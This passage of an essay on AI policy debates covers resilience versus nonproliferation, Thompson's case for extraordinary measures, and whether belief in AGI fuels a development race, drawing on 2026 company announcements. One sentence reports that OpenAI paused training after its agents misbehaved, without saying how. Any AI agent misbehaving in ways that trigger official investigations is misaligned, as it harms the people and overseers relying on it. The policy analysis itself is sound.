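Acemoglu's forecast is small partly because he thinks companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. He thinks the gains would be much bigger if they built tools that give reliable information to electricians, nurses and teachers, such as a system that helps an electrician diagnose a fault she has never seen before. The change he wants may, in his view, require new institutions and regulation.

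Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They point out that enforcing limits on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that seriously tried to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models, control what researchers publish, and tighten the rules each time the technology improved.

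The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes an example of resilience from computer security. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Governments didn't ban these programs, which became standard tools for defenders. To guard against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

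Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. He thinks AI is abnormal because its risks surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including keeping some products off the market. He can consistently hold both views because, as they acknowledge, the argument about jobs is separate from the argument about danger. Criminals can use AI immediately, even though businesses need years to reorganise around it.

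This difference is also a problem for resilience, which requires schools, hospitals and power companies to adopt new defences. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory, such organisations adopt new things slowly. If attackers can use a new model within a day and a hospital needs three years to protect itself, the hospital is exposed for most of that time. Delaying release by a few months would not solve this, but it would help defenders who used the time well. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They say that the transition won't be smooth, that testing models before release could give defenders time, and that the American government is bad at the patient work resilience needs.

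Despite their different forecasts, the camps agree on some policies. Kapoor and Narayanan say both sides support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and complain that the federal government has adopted none of these measures. People can support them without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, because the measures impose little burden if AI turns out to be ordinary and are valuable if it doesn't.

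### Does believing in AGI cause the race to build it?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who think AGI is inevitable feel immense pressure to build it first, which pushes companies and states "to stop at nothing". Their one prediction about policy is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They hope that a better sense of how uncertain AGI is will give governments and companies room to choose.

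The mechanism is plausible. A laboratory that thinks a rival will build AGI in 2028 regardless would expect to lose its lead by pausing for six months, without delaying AGI. If it thinks nobody else is close, it would expect a pause to delay AGI and would have much less to lose. Its decision therefore depends most on what it thinks rivals will do. A laboratory could be quite unsure that AGI is possible and still race, because it fears what would happen if AGI is possible.

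In 2026 the leading developers supplied evidence on both sides. Semafor's February article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles what Fisher and Severini describe.

Then on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Sam Altman agreed, although Fisher and Severini had quoted him in 2021 calling the future that AI would bring "unstoppable". Both men still believed that AI would transform the world. Amodei wrote the same month that AI improving itself was "starting to happen across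 the industry", and his confidence about this seems to have been part of why he wanted to go slower. People who expect AI to transform the world can therefore call for restraint as well as race to build it.

The companies' actions are more informative than their requests. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match. Neither promised to slow down regardless of what the other did, as one would expect if competition were keeping them both from slowing down. But OpenAI did pause some work on its own. It stopped training its most capable models after its agents misbehaved, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that it had shelved a release planned for October. These pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes stop work despite competition. However, they followed specific failures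 that had embarrassed the company and attracted official investigations, and OpenAI kept its target date for an automated AI researcher.

Others showed less interest in slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The voluntary accord that he and six technology companies signed that month covers internal controls and outside auditors, but not the pace of development.

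Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 accused chief executives who warn about AI of wanting rules that would keep competitors behind their own companies. That motive may explain some of the support for regulation, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would shelve a finished product and give its rivals a chance to catch up.

Fisher and Severini are probably right that belief in AGI has intensified the race, since investors seem unlikely to have funded it on this scale otherwise. But they overstate the role of belief in inevitability. Companies also compete because AI already earns them tens of billions of dollars, and governments compete because they fear each other. If everyone involved became a weak sceptic and expected only a useful technology that improves for another twenty years, they would still have most of these reasons to compete.
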